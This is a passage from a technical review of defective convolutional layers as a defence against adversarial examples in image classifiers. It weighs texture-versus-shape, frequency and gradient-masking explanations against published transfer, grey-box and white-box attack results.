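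The same two distributions also fit the 2 × 2 result. If shuffling lowers the leads by enough to give the ordinary network its published score of 99.5%, the defective one scores 96.7%, compared with a published 96.3%. For the 8 × 8 grid, the same method predicts about 5% for the defective network, and the published figure is 9%. The defective network therefore does better on the smallest pieces than its narrower leads would suggest. Those pieces preserve little except texture, so a shift away from texture should have made it do worse. The example shows that the shuffle results alone are not enough to tell whether the defective network relies on different cues or is less certain in general, though it does not prove that the leads differ in this way.

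The Random Mask test partly meets this objection by requiring more than 99% confidence from both networks. But 99% confidence corresponds to log-odds of 4.6 and 99.99% to 9.2, so both networks can pass the threshold even when one's log-odds are about twice the other's.

The fixed mask is another reason to expect a loss from shuffling, because a masked network's response to a feature depends on the feature's position. A piece of the image that produced a strong response in its original place may produce a weak one after shuffling, whether it contains fur or part of an outline.

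Training on objects in many different positions probably limits this effect, though less for rare details. The published tests don't show how much of the loss comes from position, because they never move an object without also breaking it up.

Shuffling also adds straight seams across the full width or height of the image, six for a 4 × 4 grid and fourteen for an 8 × 8 grid. If defective networks are more sensitive to long edges, these seams could reduce their accuracy more. This would be a kind of sensitivity to outlines, but it would not show that the networks recognise objects by their shape.

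### What the stylised pictures add

All five defective networks do better on Stylized-ImageNet. Lower certainty cannot easily explain this, because a network that was only less certain should do worse on any unusual picture. The stylised test is therefore the better evidence that defective networks depend less on the original texture.

The gains are small in absolute terms, however. The defective ResNet-18 still misclassifies about four in five stylised pictures, although it classified all the originals correctly. VGG-19 more than doubles its score, but it starts so low that it still ends below the four other ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues showed that ResNet-50 can learn to classify by shape when it trains on Stylized-ImageNet instead of ImageNet. Running such a network through the same two tests would have provided a standard for comparison, by showing how much reliance on shape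 improves accuracy on stylised pictures and reduces it on shuffled ones.

The results of the two tests also fit together poorly. If both tests measured the same shift from texture to shape, the designs that lose the most on shuffled pictures should gain the most on stylised ones, but in the published figures they tend to gain the least. DenseNet-121 and SENet-18 have the largest losses on 4 × 4 shuffled pictures and the two smallest gains on stylised ones, while VGG-19 loses the least and gains the most. The rank correlation between loss and gain, which Luo and colleagues do not calculate, is −0.9.

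With only five designs, chance alone would produce a correlation this negative about 4% of the time, so the pattern is only suggestive. One possible explanation is that the masks both reduce the network's dependence on texture and make it more fragile on unusual pictures of any kind. This fragility would worsen the loss on shuffled pictures and reduce the gain on stylised ones. VGG-19, which has masks in only four of its sixteen convolutional layers, may be the least affected.

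A network can also be more accurate on stylised pictures because it tolerates disturbed detail in general. Luo and colleagues added random noise to pictures at ten strengths, and the masked network was more accurate than the ordinary one at every strength. A network that tolerates noise better may also tolerate distorted texture better, without relying more on shape.

Pictures with conflicting cues would test that weight directly, because they offer the network a choice between two definite answers. The usual score is the shape bias, the share of shape-based answers among all answers that match one of the two cues:

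$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

Suppose an ordinary network names the shape's class for 150 of 1,000 such pictures and the texture's class for 450, while a defective network names the shape's class for 200 and the texture's for 600. Accuracy on shape rises from 15% to 20%, about as much as ResNet-18 gains on stylised pictures. But both networks have a shape bias of 25%, because the defective one is better at using both cues. Neither paper on defective networks reports a shape bias, although *Defective Convolutional Networks* takes its stylised pictures from the work by Geirhos and colleagues that also introduced the conflicting pictures.

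The shuffled and stylised pictures come from ImageNet, while most of the defence rates come from CIFAR-10, whose pictures are so small that a surface pattern such as fur covers very few pixels. A network trained on CIFAR-10 could respond to the same masks by using different cues.

### Perturbations that resemble the wrong class

Luo and colleagues' evidence about networks trained on small images comes from attacks on the defective networks themselves. They reason that if a network relies on shape, a successful perturbation has to change the shape. They therefore ran MI-FGSM on defective ResNet-18s, with $p = 0.2$ in the first layer and the next two blocks, or $p = 0.1$ in those two blocks only, and on an ordinary ResNet-18 for comparison. The perturbation limits on CIFAR-10 were 16 and 32.

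The perturbations computed on the ordinary network look like noise, while those computed on the defective networks contain recognisable parts of the wrong class, such as a frog's mouth. Luo and colleagues suggest that some of the pictures may fool people too. They made similar pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with perturbation limits of 32 and 64.

These limits of 32 and 64, an eighth and a quarter of the full range of pixel values, leave much more room for drawing than the limit of 8 used in many attacks. The ordinary network's perturbations still look like noise, so the large limits alone cannot explain the difference. But a frog's mouth is a local part, not the outline of a whole frog. Luo and colleagues also note that their pictures agree with earlier findings by Tsipras and others that robust models in general learn representations closer to what people notice.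 If so, meaningful perturbations may be a sign of robustness from any source, and they give little evidence about whether shape produced it.

In a small user study, thirteen people each saw 50 pairs of adversarial examples, one computed on a defective network and one on an ordinary network, each shown with the label its network had assigned. They had to choose the picture that better matched its label. All thirteen chose the defective network's picture more often, on average about 32 times out of 50.

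If people had chosen at random, all thirteen would have leaned towards the defective networks in only about one in 8,000 studies. The preference is therefore probably real, but it is moderate, since people thought the ordinary network's picture matched its label better in about 36% of the pairs.

The task also limits the conclusion, because people who see the label "frog" may find something frog-like in a picture they would otherwise call a bird. The study shows that one picture matched its label better than another, not that anyone mistook a bird for a frog. The study also did not test why a picture matched. A patch of green skin could improve the match through colour or texture without changing the outline. In a stricter version, people would name the object without seeing a label, and researchers would compare their answers for the original and perturbed pictures.

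### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Reliance on shape, dependence on position and narrower leads would all lower accuracy on shuffled pictures, but they predict different results in other experiments. The table lists these predictions for a defective network compared with an ordinary one of the same design. The experiments need no new attack and, apart from the mask, no new kind of network. The predictions come from the reasoning above, not from published results.

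| Experiment | More reliance on shape | Features tied to positions | Narrower leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with conflicting shape and texture | Higher shape bias | Little change in shape bias | Little change in shape bias |
| Whole pictures shifted, with outlines intact | Little extra loss | Clear extra loss | Some extra loss |
| Shuffled pictures, matched for the size of the lead | Extra loss remains | Extra loss remains | Extra loss disappears |

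The conflicting pictures are the most informative of these, because shape bias should rise clearly only if the network relies on shape. The test would be most useful at several keep probabilities. If the defence works by shifting the network towards shape, shape bias should rise steadily as $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, just as the defence rates do. It should also rise much less in a network with whole channels switched off, which resists transfer attacks less well.

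## Does relying less on texture make a network robust?

If fixed masks do make a network rely less on texture, this explains its resistance to attacks only if texture is what makes networks easy to fool. Discussions of texture and robustness often run three claims together:

1. Ordinary networks classify mainly by texture.
2. Networks that withstand attacks rely more on shape.
3. Making a network rely more on shape makes it withstand attacks.

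Only the third claim would justify a defence built on shape. The other two can be true even if the third is false, for instance if adversarial training produces both robustness and a reliance on shape, but neither causes the other.

"Robustness" can mean accuracy under attack or accuracy on corrupted images, where the damage (noise, blur, fog) is not designed to mislead the network. Geirhos and colleagues reported that a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet was more accurate under a wide range of image distortions. That result concerns corruption, and a network that does well on corrupted images can still fail under attack.

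### Where the preference for texture comes from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that convolutional networks learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. They attributed the texture bias of ordinary networks mainly to training. Altering the training images, for example by blurring them, raised shape bias more than changing the architecture did. This is discouraging for a defence that changes the architecture but not the training images, although fixing 90% of a layer's units at zero is a more drastic change than replacing one standard design with another.

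Ordinary networks also seem to contain shape features that they barely use. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) took a network trained on ordinary pictures, froze its convolutional weights, and retrained only the scale and shift in its normalisation layers on stylised pictures. On 400 pictures with conflicting cues, the number of answers that matched the shape rose from 63 to 130.

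Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that the bias exists. They object that the pictures with conflicting shape and texture have texture across the background as well as on the object, and that the supposed texture includes colour and pieces of contour. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

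Their own method weakens one kind of information at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. They used 800 pictures from 16 everyday categories. Shuffling the pieces of a picture cut into a 3 × 3 grid weakens global shape, and using a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the parts of an object. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, weakens texture, and conversion to grey removes colour. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

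| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the difference between them supports the view that training matters more than design.

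The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable because the method weakens them by different amounts. The researchers found that the bilateral filter leaves 52% of a picture's texture score, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves only 18% of its shape score. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removes shape would probably reduce the network's accuracy more. The researchers acknowledge that their methods reduce each feature without eliminating it, and that shuffling adds artificial block edges.

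Burgert and colleagues adopted the shuffle test of Luo and colleagues, and their measurements fit the earlier ones, but the two groups interpret them differently. Luo and colleagues take high accuracy on large pieces as a sign of texture, while Burgert and colleagues take low accuracy on small pieces as a sign that the network needs parts of objects. Large pieces contain both texture and parts, so either interpretation is possible.

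If ordinary networks mainly use local shape, the case for defective layers needs restating, because a masked network that relied on outlines would have moved from one kind of shape to another, not from texture to shape.

The effect of relying less on texture also depends on the subject of the images. When Burgert and colleagues weakened texture, networks for aerial and satellite photographs lost much more accuracy than networks for other subjects, so a defence that sacrifices texture would reduce their accuracy more.

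### Shape in adversarially trained networks

The second claim has better support. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) trained eleven ResNet-18s on each of three datasets: nine adversarially, one normally, and one deliberately undertrained. The undertrained network is a useful control because its accuracy on clean images is about as low as some adversarially trained networks' accuracy.

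On stylised pictures from Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories, the ordinary network scored 16.8%, the undertrained one 9.8% and the adversarially trained ones 19.8% to 22.5%. On stylised Tiny-ImageNet the figures were 7.3%, 7.2% and 15.1% to 21.1%. All these scores count only pictures whose clean versions the network classified correctly. Low clean accuracy therefore cannot explain the adversarially trained networks' advantage. Maps of the pixels that most affected each network's answer showed that these networks responded mainly to the contours of objects, which also suggests that they rely less on texture.

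*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) confirmed the link using images whose shape and texture indicate different classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.21. Adversarial training raised it to 0.37 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 and to 0.72 with a limit of 8. However, this shape bias is a property of the network as a whole. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found units inside adversarially trained networks that detected low-level features and were neither strongly shape-biased nor strongly texture-biased.

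Zhang and Zhu's results are also evidence against the third claim, although Zhang and Zhu do not say so. On Tiny-ImageNet, training on FGSM examples with a limit of 8 raised accuracy on stylised pictures from 7.3% to 15.1%, yet PGD still reduced the network's accuracy to 0.01%, the same as for the ordinary network. The networks trained on PGD examples with limits of 1 and 8 had similar accuracy on stylised pictures (18.3% and 18.8%) but very different accuracy under attack (0.18% and 14.25%).

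On Caltech-256, as the PGD training limit rose from 1 to 8, robustness rose steadily while accuracy on stylised pictures fell from 22.1% to 19.8%. Zhang and Zhu did find that the more robust networks did better on pictures whose texture was removed in another way, by pushing pixel values towards black or white. But a network can get better at classifying stylised pictures without becoming hard to attack.

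### Informative Dropout

A direct test of the third claim is to train a network to rely more on shape, without adversarial training, and then attack it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, using a form of dropout that targets repetitive parts of an image.

Their method assumes that texture repeats itself and shape mostly does not. A patch of fur or clear sky looks much like the patches around it, while a corner of an outline looks different. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes a patch $p$ of the layer's input. The method scores this patch by its self-information, $I(p) = -\log q(p)$, where $q(p)$ is the probability of seeing such a patch in that neighbourhood, so surprising patches score high.

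The probability $q$ is unknown, so Shi and colleagues estimate it by comparing the patch with those around it:

$$S(p) = \sum_{p' \in N(p)} e^{-\lVert p - p' \rVert^2 / 2h^2}, \qquad I(p) = -\log S(p) + \text{constant}.$$

The neighbourhood $N(p)$ contains 7 × 7 = 49 patches, including $p$ itself. An identical patch adds 1 to the sum and a very different one adds almost nothing, so $S(p)$ is roughly the number of patches similar to $p$. The bandwidth $h$ sets how similar a patch must be to count.

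During training, the method picks units at random and sets them to zero. The chance of picking a unit is proportional to

$$e^{-I(p)/T} \propto S(p)^{1/T},$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly repetition counts. In a flat region all 49 patches match, so $S = 49$. On a straight edge only the seven patches along the edge match, so $S = 7$, and at a sharp corner $S$ is about 1. With $T = 1$, each draw is therefore 49 times as likely to pick a unit over the flat region as one over the corner. With $T = 0.5$ the ratio is 2,401 to 1. As $T$ grows very large all units become equally likely, and the method turns into ordinary dropout.

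The number of draws in each channel is $r_0$ times the number of units. Because the method can draw the same unit more than once, $r_0 = 1.5$ would zero about 78% of units if all were equally likely, and fewer when the draws concentrate on repetitive regions. In ResNet-18, Shi and colleagues apply the method to the first convolutional layer and, in some settings, the first block. After training, they remove it and fine-tune the network on clean pictures. Unlike the zeros in a defective layer, these depend on the picture and are absent during testing.

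Repetition is only a rough measure of texture. An animal's bold stripes differ from their surroundings, so the method mostly keeps them. At low temperatures it may remove very little texture. In one experiment on photographs, Shi and colleagues set $T$ to 0.03, where a patch that resembles 49 others is twice as likely to lose its unit as one that resembles 48, and a patch that resembles 24 almost never loses it. Nearly all the lost units then lie over plain surfaces. Their main numerical evidence for a shift towards shape is again a shuffle test, in which accuracy on a 4 × 4 grid fell from 93.0% to 79.9%.

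They attacked ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD. The table gives accuracy in each case.

| ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary training | With Informative Dropout | Adversarial training | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.57% | 94.08% | 86.62% | 86.50% |
| 1 | 55.26% | 59.35% | 82.03% | 82.06% |
| 2 | 7.99% | 12.41% | 77.44% | 77.41% |
| 8 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 42.05% | 43.19% |

Informative Dropout raises accuracy under attack by about four points when the perturbation limit is 1 or 2, but lowers accuracy on clean pictures by half a point. At 8, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, it adds nothing. Combined with adversarial training, it adds 1.1 points at a limit of 8 and nothing at the smaller limits. With 10,000 test pictures, sampling error alone could produce a 1.1-point difference.

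These attacks use each network's own gradients, which transfer attacks do not, so the figures cannot be compared with those showing how well defective networks withstand transfer attacks. The results here do show that a network can become more sensitive to shuffling, which supposedly indicates reliance on shape, and still have adversarial examples within a limit of 8 for almost every picture.

The evidence for defective layers lacks a comparison with ordinary dropout in the same bottom layers. Shi and colleagues made a similar comparison for Informative Dropout, but on a different task, recognising new bird species from a single example of each. Accuracy was 35.2% without dropout, 35.5% with ordinary dropout and 37.9% with Informative Dropout at $T = 1$. At least for that task, the location of the zeros therefore mattered more than their presence.

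### Corrupted pictures

The results on corruptions are also mixed. Shi and colleagues tested 18 mild corruptions of pictures from Caltech-256, and Informative Dropout improved accuracy on 12 of them. It raised accuracy by three to four points on all four kinds of noise but lowered it by two to four points on all four kinds of blur.

They attribute the losses to blur's effect on shape, but blur destroys fine texture even more. Burgert and colleagues found that Gaussian blur left 66% of a picture's shape score and 35% of its texture score. A network that had shifted from relying on surface texture to relying on overall shape should handle blur better than an ordinary one, so the losses are evidence against the claim that the method causes this shift.

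Mummadi and colleagues set out to separate shape bias from robustness to corruptions. Stylised pictures make texture a poor guide to the class, but they also expose the network to a great variety of appearances. To separate these effects, the researchers trained ResNet-18s on edge maps (black-and-white drawings of a picture's contours), stylised pictures and various combinations. Every network also trained on ordinary pictures, and all reached about 87% clean accuracy on 20 ImageNet classes.

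The table gives each network's answers on 100 pictures with conflicting cues, and its average accuracy over 15 corruptions at five strengths. The shape bias is calculated here from the two columns of answers.

| Additional training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.69% |
| Stylised | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.64% |
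| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.01% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.81% |
| Edge maps, then stylised | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.55% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with ordinary pictures | 22 | 13 | 63% | 78.96% |

Mummadi and colleagues judge shape bias mainly by the number of shape answers. On that measure, training on edge maps produces a stronger bias than training on stylised pictures (46 answers against 34), but accuracy on corrupted pictures is much lower. The order of the biases reverses under the usual ratio, which also counts texture answers, because the network trained on stylised pictures hardly ever answers by texture. Whether the network with the stronger shape bias is less accurate on corrupted pictures therefore depends, in this comparison, on how shape bias is defined.

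Two other results do not support the idea that relying less on texture makes a network robust. Training on edge maps raised shape bias far above the ordinary network's on both measures, yet accuracy on corrupted pictures fell by 2.7 points. Training on blended pictures gave the best accuracy of all, but a weaker shape bias than training on any other altered pictures. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variety in the training pictures produces the robustness and that the shape bias is a by-product. This explanation cannot account for defective networks' tolerance of noise, because they train on unmodified pictures.

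### Attacks on 48 versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper tested the link between texture reliance and robustness by attacking 48 networks. All have the ResNet-50 architecture and differ only in training, so architecture can't explain differences in their robustness. They attacked each network with 40 steps of PGD on its own gradients, within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5. They used such a small limit because most networks without adversarial training would fail completely against a larger one.

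The table shows seven of the networks. The low-frequency score is the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps when a filter removes fine detail. The last column is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, so that networks with different clean accuracy can be compared. NoisyMix, DeepAugment and AugMix are methods of altering training images.

| Training | Shape bias | Low-frequency score | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share kept |
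|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 0.63 | 76.15% | 18.39% | 24% |
| Stylised pictures only | 0.81 | 0.56 | 60.18% | 12.33% | 20% |
| Newer recipe (Torchvision V2) | 0.17 | 0.66 | 80.34% | 39.90% | 50% |
| NoisyMix | 0.32 | 0.75 | 77.05% | 50.70% | 66% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 0.84 | 75.80% | 40.40% | 53% |
| Adversarial, limit 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 72.04% | 66.39% | 92% |
| Adversarial, limit 8 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 54.53% | 52.57% | 96% |

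The network trained only on stylised pictures is the most shape-biased of the 48 networks and has the lowest accuracy under attack. Its low clean accuracy alone does not explain this, because it also keeps a smaller share of its clean accuracy under attack than the ordinary network does. The Torchvision network is slightly more texture-biased than the ordinary network but keeps twice as large a share. Among networks without adversarial training, Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant correlation between shape bias and accuracy under attack.

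Among adversarially trained networks, reported accuracy under attack peaks at a shape bias of about 0.5 and then falls, mostly because accuracy on clean images falls. As the perturbation limit used in training rises from 0.5 to 8, shape bias rises from 0.37 to 0.72, and the share of clean accuracy kept under attack rises from 88% to 96%. Shape bias and resistance increase together here, but the strength of the adversarial training drives both, so the pattern cannot show that one causes the other.

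One comparison in the collection favours the third claim. Two networks were trained with the same kind of augmentation, one aimed at shape and the other at texture. The shape network had a shape bias of 0.28 and an accuracy under attack of 25.2%, compared with 0.20 and 16.8% for the texture network. A third network, trained to balance the two cues, did as well as the shape network (26.0%). Discouraging reliance on texture may therefore help somewhat, as it did with Informative Dropout at small perturbation limits. The effect is modest compared with that of NoisyMix, which reaches 50.7% with only a slightly higher shape bias.

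### The frequency account

A rival explanation, based on spatial frequency instead of texture and shape, is that networks are easy to fool because they use faint high-frequency patterns that a small perturbation can overwrite. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry gradual changes across the picture and high frequencies carry changes from one pixel to the next. This division only partly matches the one between texture and shape, because the large patches on a cow are a low-frequency texture and a sharp outline contains high frequencies.

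For example, a row of four pixels across the edge of a bright object might have the values (184, 172, 66, 58). One model uses the fine-grained score $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$, which is 20, and another uses the coarse score $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4$, which is 232. Each model is right as long as its score is positive.

An FGSM step of 8 against the fine-grained model gives (176, 180, 58, 66). The fine-grained score drops to −12, so that model is now wrong, but the coarse score stays at 232. A step of the same size against the coarse model lowers its score only to 200. The coarse model has two separate advantages. Perturbations computed on the fine-grained model do not change its score, and it starts with a larger margin because brightness in natural pictures varies more over long distances than between neighbouring pixels. The first advantage is enough to stop a transfer attack, but only the second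 helps against an attacker who knows the model.

Gavrikov and Keuper tested this account on 48 real networks by keeping only the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of each ImageNet picture's frequency spectrum. A network's low-frequency score is the share of its clean accuracy that it retained, averaged over the four cutoffs. Networks with higher scores tended to be more accurate under attack. The network trained on stylised pictures has nearly four times the shape bias of the ordinary network but a lower low-frequency score (0.56 against 0.63). It is less robust than the ordinary network, which supports the low-frequency explanation over the shape-bias one.

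The low-frequency score does not fully explain robustness. The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has the highest score in the collection, 0.84, but is far less robust than the adversarially trained networks, which score between 0.73 and 0.78 at ℓ∞ limits from 0.5 to 8. Ordinary networks also do not depend on high frequencies alone. With the low frequencies removed instead, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept only about 1% of its accuracy, although high frequencies may still change its decisions under attack.

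The frequency account suggests another explanation for the transfer results on defective networks. If the masks force later layers to combine scattered units over a wide area, rapid pixel-to-pixel changes may largely cancel out, and perturbations from ordinary source models would be much less effective. Smoother perturbations should then transfer better. The attack by Dong and colleagues produces smoother perturbations by blurring the source model's gradient, which removes high frequencies. The frequency account therefore predicts the attack's success as well as their own explanation does. Running the attack on defective networks at several keep probabilities, alongside the filter experiment, would show whether the networks' resistance depends on frequency.

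## What happens when the attacker knows about the defence?

An attacker who doesn't know about defective layers will probably compute perturbations on an ordinary network. One who does know can train a source model with defective layers, since the design is public and the training needs only ordinary images. The defence is much weaker against this attacker, and it gives almost no protection against one who also has the target's parameters.

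### A defective source against a defective target

Luo and colleagues ran this grey-box test on CIFAR-10, with 20 steps of PGD within ℓ∞ = 16 and a ResNet-18 as both source and target. The table combines these results with those for an ordinary source. Each row gives the defence rates for one target, and a dash means the paper reports no result.

| Target | Ordinary source | Source at $p = 0.5$ | Source at $p = 0.3$ |
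|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.98% | – | – |
| $p = 0.5$ | 53.89% | 30.90% | 40.49% |
| $p = 0.5$, mask redrawn | – | 32.77% | 40.39% |
| $p = 0.3$ | 78.23% | 59.24% | 36.84% |
| $p = 0.3$, mask redrawn | – | 57.45% | 37.04% |

For the target at $p = 0.3$, the defence rate falls from 78.23% against an ordinary source to 36.84% against a source with the same keep probability. Against a source at $p = 0.5$, the rate is between these two. Each of the two defective targets is weakest against a source with its own keep probability.

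The attacker does not need to know which units are defective, so keeping the mask secret gains the defender almost nothing. A source and target at $p = 0.3$ with different masks give 37.04%, practically the same as a pair that shares a mask.

This result suggests that defective networks with the same keep probability learn similar features even when their masks differ, as Luo and colleagues also conclude. If each random mask led its network to learn different features, two defective networks would differ from each other as much as from an ordinary network, and attacks would transfer poorly between them. The similarity is bad for the defender, because an attacker can reproduce a systematic difference from ordinary networks by training one more defective network.

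Much of the defence depends on the attacker's choice of source. An ordinary target still classifies 5.98% of its pictures correctly when attacked from an ordinary source. The defective target at $p = 0.3$ beats that figure by 72 points against the same source, but by only 31 points against a source of its own kind. By this rough comparison, more than half of the gain disappears. The remaining 31 points are not necessarily due to robustness either, since two defective networks may resemble each other less than two ordinary ones do.

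The starting figure of 78.23% is uncertain, because Luo and colleagues give 39.61% in the Random Mask paper for the same pair of networks and the same stated PGD settings. If the grey-box test had used that stronger attack, the drop would be only from 39.61% to 36.84%. It probably did not, because the source at $p = 0.5$ would then have been a worse choice for the attacker (59.24%) than an ordinary network (39.61%), whereas with FGSM it is the better choice.

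### Attacks in the other direction

The FGSM results come from a grey-box test in the Random Mask paper, also with perturbations limited to ℓ∞ = 16. Luo and colleagues included an ordinary network as a target, so the test covers attacks in both directions between ordinary and masked networks.

| Target | Ordinary source | Source at $p = 0.5$ | Source at $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.91% | 20.90% | 28.42% |
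| $p = 0.5$ | 28.83% | 20.22% | 23.24% |
| $p = 0.3$ | 49.14% | 31.30% | 23.26% |

Here the defended target's advantage at $p = 0.3$ shrinks from 35 points against an ordinary source to 9 points against a source that also has the defence. That is a loss of about three quarters, compared with 57% for PGD.

The first row shows the effect of mismatch alone, because the ordinary network has no defence. Its defence rate still doubles, from 13.91% to 28.42%, when the perturbations come from a network at $p = 0.3$.

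Mismatch does not explain everything, however, because the effect is not symmetrical. Perturbations from the ordinary network fool the target at $p = 0.3$ on 51% of pictures, while perturbations from that target fool the ordinary network on 72%. Defective networks may rely on features that ordinary networks also use, but ignore some of the fragile features that ordinary networks add. Or ordinary networks may just be easier to disturb with any change of this size.

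An attacker who only suspects that the target is defective can use a source at $p = 0.3$, which fools all three targets on at least 71% of pictures. It also fools an ordinary DenseNet-121 on 72% and an ordinary VGG-19 on 79%. An ordinary ResNet-18 source does only 8 and 5 points better on these two networks.

### Attacks on the target's own gradients

In a white-box attack there is no mismatch, because the attacker computes the perturbation on the target itself. Luo and colleagues report these defence rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using PGD with steps of size 1:

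| ℓ∞ limit | Steps | Ordinary | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 23.80% | 38.16% | 49.01% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.16% | 6.67% | 18.93% |
| 8 | 10 | 0.02% | 0.12% | 2.86% |

The masks help a little. At a limit of 2, the network at $p = 0.3$ still classifies about twice as many pictures correctly as the ordinary one, so its nearest adversarial examples tend to lie slightly further from the original pictures. At a limit of 8, both networks fail on nearly every picture.

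The defence is probably weaker than the figure of 2.86% suggests. With steps of size 1, a pixel value needs eight steps in the same direction to reach the limit, so ten steps leave little room to correct a poor start. A longer attack, or one that tries several starting points, would probably succeed on some of the remaining pictures.

The same network design still classifies 78.23% of its pictures correctly under perturbations of up to 16 transferred from an ordinary ResNet-18, but it misclassifies 97.14% under perturbations of up to 8 computed on the network itself. If both tests used the same pictures, at least 75% of them (97.14 + 78.23 − 100) would withstand the transferred perturbation but be misclassified under the other, which has half the size limit.

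Most of these adversarial examples therefore differ from those that ordinary networks share. Nakkiran's ResNet-18s had shown a similar separation, but only under an attack designed to produce it. The masks mainly change which small perturbations fool the network and do little to reduce their number.

Neither paper gives white-box results for $p = 0.1$ or lower, where resistance to transfer is strongest. The trend from $p = 0.5$ to $p = 0.3$ suggests that such networks would do somewhat better, but the published figures do not show how much.

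### Should examples that fool people count?

In the Random Mask paper, Luo and colleagues respond to the white-box results by arguing that some perturbations computed on defective networks may fool people too. They write that pictures altered this way should probably not count as adversarial examples or be used to measure white-box robustness. They also ask why two pictures that are close in ℓ∞ distance must belong to the same class.

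In principle, an adversarial example matters because the network's classification changes while the correct classification stays the same. If a perturbation really turns an image of a bird into an image of a frog, then "frog" is the correct classification.

But whether the argument holds for the white-box results depends on the size of the perturbations. The pictures that Luo and colleagues show all have perturbation limits of 16 or more, while the white-box failures occur at 8 and below. At a limit of 4, which allows each pixel value to change by less than 2% of its range, the network at $p = 0.3$ already fails on 81% of pictures. Neither paper shows pictures at these smaller limits, and the thirteen-person user study does not state its perturbation size.

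A calculation shows how often people would have to be fooled. Suppose that a share $h$ of the successful examples at a limit of 8 also fools people, and that the experimenter leaves these examples out. The defence rate becomes

$$\frac{2.86}{100 - 97.14\,h}.$$

If half of the successful adversarial examples also fool people, excluding those examples raises the defence rate only to 5.6%. For the rate to reach 50%, people would have to be fooled by about 97% of the successful examples. Even if the examples that fool people were counted as successes for the network, people would have to be fooled by nearly half of the successful examples for a 50% rate.

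There is also some evidence that a change of 8 usually leaves the original class visible. The adversarially trained network in the experiments by Shi and colleagues kept an accuracy of 42% within that limit, which no classifier could do if such changes routinely turned one object into another.

The reply is stronger against the grey-box results, which use a limit of 16. At that size, some perturbations from a defective source may show recognisable parts of the wrong class, so a target that responds to them is not clearly wrong. Repeating the grey-box test at a limit of 8 would largely remove this doubt.

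### An attack that needs no gradients

Luo and colleagues also ran the boundary attack, which uses only the target's answers, on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures and measured how close it came to the originals. For each picture they divided the squared ℓ2 length of the final perturbation $P_i$ by the number of values $N$, then took the median:

$$S = \mathrm{median}_i \left( \frac{\lVert P_i \rVert_2^2}{N} \right).$$

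The score is 0.0000073 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.000035 for a defective one at $p = 0.1$. This looks like a fivefold improvement, but the score measures squared distance. With $N = 3{,}072$ and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the median distances are

$$\sqrt{3072 \times 0.0000073} \approx 0.15 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{3072 \times 0.000035} \approx 0.33.$$

The attacker therefore needs a perturbation about 2.2 times as large. The root-mean-square change per value rises from about 0.7 to 1.5 on the 0–255 scale.

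Benchmarks on CIFAR-10 commonly use an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Half of the tested pictures have an adversarial example for the defective network within 0.33, so the network would misclassify at least half of them under attack at that limit. The measured distances are upper bounds, because a longer random search might find closer examples.

Under the same attack, SpatialDropout and DropBlock score 0.0000072 and 0.0000061, no better than the ordinary network. Label smoothing, which trains a network to make less confident predictions, scores 0.0000068. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work that classes it as gradient masking, which would explain why it gives no protection here. Defective layers do give some protection, so at least part of their effect is a real increase in distance.

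### Do the masks hide the gradient?

Gradient masking can make a defence look strong in a white-box test because it leaves the attacker without useful gradients for finding adversarial examples, even though those examples still exist.

For example, suppose the first toy model outputs only 1 for "cat" and 0 for "not cat" instead of its score. A tiny change to any value of the cat picture leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is zero and FGSM does not change the picture. However, the adversarial example at a distance of 8 still makes the output 0. An attacker can find it by running FGSM on the second toy model, whose score is visible and whose weights have the same signs as the first model's.

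Randomness can also hide a gradient. In the Random Mask paper, Luo and colleagues cite Athalye and others, who argue that defences that randomly transform the image protect only by hiding the gradient, and that attackers can defeat them by averaging over the randomness.

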